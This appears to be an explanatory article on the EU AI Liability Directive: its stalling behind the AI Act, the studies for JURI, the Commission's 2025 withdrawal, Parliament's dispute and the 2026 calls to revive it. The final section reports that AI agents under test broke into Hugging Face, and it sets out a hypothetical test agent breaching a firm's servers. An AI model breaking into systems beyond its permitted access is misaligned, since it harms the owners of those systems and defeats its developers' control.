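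Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, the victim can sue the company that stores and ships the product.

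National parliaments have limited freedom to extend these product liability rules, because Article 3 generally forbids both stricter and weaker versions. They can still help excluded victims through separate rules on fault or operator liability.

### National laws and the December 2026 deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In January 2026, HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) described progress in France, Germany, Italy and Spain as fragmented. By June, about a third of member states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Northern Ireland must also apply the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out.

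A country that misses the deadline could harm claimants, because under EU law an injured person normally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. The country's courts must then interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products that first go on sale or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 law continues to govern older products, so for some years the date of supply may determine how much help a claimant gets. An older AI system may still come under the new rules, because the preamble treats a substantial modification, through an update or continuous learning, as a new release on the date it happens. A diagnostic program sold in 2025 could therefore be covered after a major update in 2027, though a claimant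 might first have to prove that the update was substantial.

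## Why the directive stalled and was withdrawn, and the calls to bring it back

### Waiting for the AI Act

The AI Liability Directive took its definition of high-risk systems from the AI Act, along with many of the duties whose breach would count as fault. Lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act in September 2022. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's chronology of the file, MEPs suspended discussions of the directive until the AI Act was adopted in 2024.

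Waiting for the AI Act made sense. If negotiators had taken recruitment software off the high-risk list, the rejected engineer could not have sought disclosure under Article 3, and MEPs who had already voted on the directive would have approved something narrower than they intended. But the delay also helped the directive's opponents. The new Product Liability Directive, which depended much less on the AI Act, went ahead, so when work on the AI Liability Directive resumed, they could argue that the EU had already updated its liability rules.

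JURI did not control this timetable. IMCO and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) led Parliament's work on the AI Act, while JURI contributed an opinion, with Voss as rapporteur. Vázquez Lázara's term as chair ended five weeks before the Commission's services sent out the July 2024 version of the directive. The file was therefore inactive for most of the time it spent in his committee, which may be why he made no public statement on it.

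National governments had made little progress either. Their officials held preliminary discussions in the Council's working party on civil law, and the Council published member states' comments in October 2024.

### The study JURI requested

JURI asked Parliament's research service for a complementary impact assessment, which was published on 19 September 2024. Philipp Hacker, who wrote it, had already criticised both of the directive's tools in 2022.

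Hacker reviewed the Commission's impact assessment for its proposal and concluded that the Commission had explored too few policy options and cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially those of strict liability. These gaps weakened the Commission's case for the lighter approach, although they do not prove that strict liability would have been better.

According to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*, the study recommended a much broader law that would cover general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can perform many different tasks), other "high-impact" systems, and ordinary software. Including ordinary software would mean claimants didn't have to argue over whether a program counted as AI.

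The study discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability, much like the graduated scheme Hacker had proposed earlier. It also recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability, the legal form Parliament had asked for in 2020.

Hacker's changes would have made the law more useful to claimants but harder to pass, because governments had shown little enthusiasm even for the Commission's modest version.

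### From a timetable to a withdrawal

When JURI discussed the proposal on 5 December 2024, members disagreed about whether the EU needed common rules on non-contractual liability for AI. Voss nevertheless set out a timetable on 21 January 2025. He would publish his draft report on 4 June, and JURI would vote in January 2026, followed by the full Parliament in February.

Voss gave the directive conditional support. Early in 2025 he told MEPs that the member states had 27 different liability laws and that a common approach would not create an administrative problem for companies. Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Voss said "we will consider dropping it" if the directive could not add value for businesses, consumers or member states.

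JURI held a hearing on 30 January that included a presentation of the complementary study. Voss opened a consultation on 3 February. On 11 February, the Commission published its 2025 work programme, which listed the directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw within six months.

The European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), the annex to its 2025 work programme, lists 37 proposals with a reason for each. The Commission gives "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason for dropping the AI Liability Directive and promises to assess whether to table another proposal or choose another approach. For several older files, but not for AI liability, it states more specifically that the proposal is "blocked" and that further progress is unlikely.

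Neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position on the directive, so negotiations between them had not begun when the Commission predicted they would fail. The Commission may well have been right.

### Explanations for the withdrawal

Some evidence supports the Commission's explanation. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes a lack of interest among EU governments from the start, with diplomats expressing indifference. Jozef Síkela, a European commissioner, told Parliament in October 2026 that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council" to take the directive forward. He was defending the Commission's decision, but the Council's slow progress is consistent with his account.

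Indifference is easier to overcome than opposition, though, and not every government was indifferent. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing work on the directive. The Commission could have waited for Voss's draft and seen how governments responded.

Governments were indifferent partly because the new Product Liability Directive already covered software, and some doubted that they needed a second law. According to Bird & Bird, Voss acknowledged the overlap in July 2024 but thought there were enough "loopholes" to justify continuing. The product rules leave out many victims and defendants, which supports his view and makes the overlap a better argument for narrowing the directive than for abandoning it.

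Neither explanation accounts for the timing, since governments had been lukewarm for more than two years and the product rules had been law for months. According to LexisNexis, the Commission added the directive to the withdrawal list "at the eleventh hour", after pressure from Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, as part of a wider push to reduce and simplify EU rules. Orgalim, an association of technology manufacturers, dated the addition to the evening of Tuesday 11 February.

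At the press briefing, Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner responsible for relations with Parliament, said that the Commission had serious doubts about proposals that were "stuck, at times for many years". This description fits much of the list, since some of the files dated from 2011 or 2012. It is less fair to the AI Liability Directive, which had been on hold for most of the time since it was proposed, pending another law, and on which the rapporteur had just started work.

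US pressure is the most speculative explanation. On the day the Commission published its programme, US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. Neither this timing nor the directive's late addition shows that Vance's criticism caused the withdrawal, and Virkkunen could have been pressing for it well before he spoke. Frattone, in Verfassungsblog, accepts that US opposition may have influenced the Commission but points out that the directive's prospects were already poor.

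Most plausibly, weak support in the Council made the directive easy to drop when the Commission wanted to show that it was cutting regulation. Virkkunen's intervention probably determined the timing of the withdrawal, and there is no comparable evidence that Washington did.

### The dispute in Parliament

Voss called the withdrawal plan a "strategic mistake", as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who sat with him on JURI, also opposed it. Voss belonged to the same political family as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, so the disagreement did not simply follow party lines.

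IMCO took the opposite view. Its rapporteur, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, had rejected the whole text before the Commission's announcement, and on 18 February he welcomed the withdrawal, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*. His objections went beyond duplication, since in 2023 he had also signed the minority position against the new Product Liability Directive, which many critics thought made the AI Liability Directive unnecessary.

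On 20 May 2025 IMCO adopted its opinion by 32 votes to 15, calling the directive premature and unnecessary and asking JURI to propose rejecting it. Calling it premature was reasonable, because courts had not yet applied the new product rules and nobody knew how often they would leave claimants without a remedy. But those rules exclude discrimination and purely financial loss by design, so waiting to see how courts apply them will not remove those exclusions.

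Industry groups such as Orgalim, which had opposed the directive, were also glad to see it go.

Virkkunen had to defend the decision before JURI in April. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism* describes lengthy questioning by MEPs, much of it about the withdrawal. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that she argued, among other things, that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states.

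Virkkunen's objection is only partly convincing. The directive would have set only minimum standards, so claimants in different countries would still have had different rights. Without it, however, each country keeps its own rules with no common minimum. The objection is a better argument for a uniform regulation, which Hacker had recommended, than for having no law.

### Formal withdrawal and a second study

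The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and spokespeople confirmed it later that month. The European Commission's formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October. Being on the February list had not guaranteed withdrawal. The October notice does not include a 2008 proposal for an anti-discrimination directive, which the Commission had described as blocked.

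On 24 July, eight days after the Commission's decision, Parliament published another study for JURI, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability – A European Perspective*. CADE Project's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules* names the law professor Andrea Bertolini as the study's author. He concluded that neither the new Product Liability Directive nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with high-risk AI. He called for a separate strict liability regime for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*.

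MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports that Bertolini criticised the withdrawal because it would probably lead to fragmented national rules, but also considered the directive in its original form worse than no legislation. The two judgments are compatible if the aim is a single strong rule for the whole EU. A weak directive could have added more procedure without making national laws much more alike, and lawmakers might then have treated the problem as solved.

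A single strict liability rule would work poorly for recruitment software because courts would still have to decide whether a rejection was unlawful. That could bring back the dispute about training data that strict liability was meant to avoid. Hacker's mixed scheme works better for such systems.

### Parliament decides not to sue

Parliament could still have asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision. On 3 December 2025, JURI, chaired by the Bulgarian liberal Ilhan Kyuchyuk, recommended against doing so by 20 votes to 2, with one abstention. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, attributed the result to solid opposition from the centre-right and to progressive MEPs who did not want to harm their case in another lawsuit.

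That other case was probably about patents. About a week earlier, the full Parliament had voted 334 to 294, with 11 abstentions, to sue over the withdrawal of a proposal on patents that companies need to follow technical standards, according to Nextory's *European Parliament to take Commission to court over technology patents* (2025). The Commission had justified both withdrawals in February in identical words, so Parliament's different responses had more to do with political support and legal tactics than with the Commission's stated reasons.

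Vázquez Lázara attended the JURI meeting and voted on other items in the same session. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025) do not list names for the liability vote, so his position is unknown. He probably voted against suing, since his group opposed a lawsuit, but Voss belonged to the same group and had publicly criticised the withdrawal.

His later work on AI has concerned the AI Act. He was a shadow rapporteur for JURI's February 2026 opinion on the "digital omnibus", a package that simplified the Act. IMCO and LIBE again led for Parliament, with the Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara as rapporteurs. The proposal amended the AI Act and a regulation on civil aviation, as the title of the European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) indicates. Neither law gives victims a claim for compensation, so his role in the file is weak evidence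 of his views on liability.

The omnibus still affects any attempt to revive the directive, because it delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Until those duties apply, a claimant cannot use a breach of them to prove fault. A directive modelled on the 2022 proposal would therefore have been delayed by the AI Act a second time.

### AI agents reopen the question in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent can carry out a series of actions, such as running programs and using websites, with little human direction. By 1 August the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI developer, about recent incidents, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

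In an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, said that the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI on 2 August. About three weeks later, he said, it began asking companies for information on their safety practices. According to Uuk, Virkkunen maintained that the Act was enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents, but several MEPs, including Voss, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak and the Italian socialist Brando Benifei, saw gaps in the law that left people and businesses without full protection.

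A hypothetical case shows that those gaps are real. A developer is testing an unreleased agent, which breaks into a small European manufacturer's servers and halts production for a week. The manufacturer cannot claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which compensates only natural persons. Even an individual's claim might fail, because the developer could argue that it had never placed the agent on the market. A fine under the AI Act would punish the developer without compensating anyone, as Benifei has pointed out. The manufacturer would have to rely on national law, and in a fault-based claim it would need to prove what went wrong in a test that only the developer could observe.

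The withdrawn directive would have helped this manufacturer only a little. Companies could have relied on it, and a court might have presumed the link between the developer's carelessness and the agent's behaviour. But disclosure orders were available only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent under test probably would not have qualified, so the manufacturer might never have obtained the logs it needed to prove carelessness. Extending the directive to general-purpose AI, as Hacker proposed in 2024, would have been more useful than reviving the old text.

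MEPs called for the directive's return in a written question to the Commission (E-10-2026-003743). The subject then came up on 22 October in a plenary debate on global AI governance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, described a split within von der Leyen's majority. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to reintroduce the legislation.

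Van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She argued that AI companies should have to pay for the damage their products cause, just as a manufacturer has to when its phone charger explodes. The new Product Liability Directive already largely requires this for consumer products. Her proposal would add most in cases where the victim is a business or the system has not been released.

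Kokalari replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet". She thought the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook, and that Europe had to lead in developing AI to shape global rules. Her first argument leaves out compensation, which the AI Act does not provide. Her second is harder to dismiss, because liability does impose costs on developers. The size of those costs is uncertain, and according to Hacker's study, the Commission never properly compared them with the benefits of strict liability.

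Voss again departed from the dominant view in his group. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reported that Voss proposed an international inspection system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems reach the market, incident notification and liability requirements. According to Stanciuc, even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

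Síkela defended the withdrawal to MEPs by pointing to the Council's reluctance and saying that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability. Parliament cannot adopt a replacement by itself. The Commission would have to propose one, and enough of the governments that showed little interest in the first version would have to vote for it.
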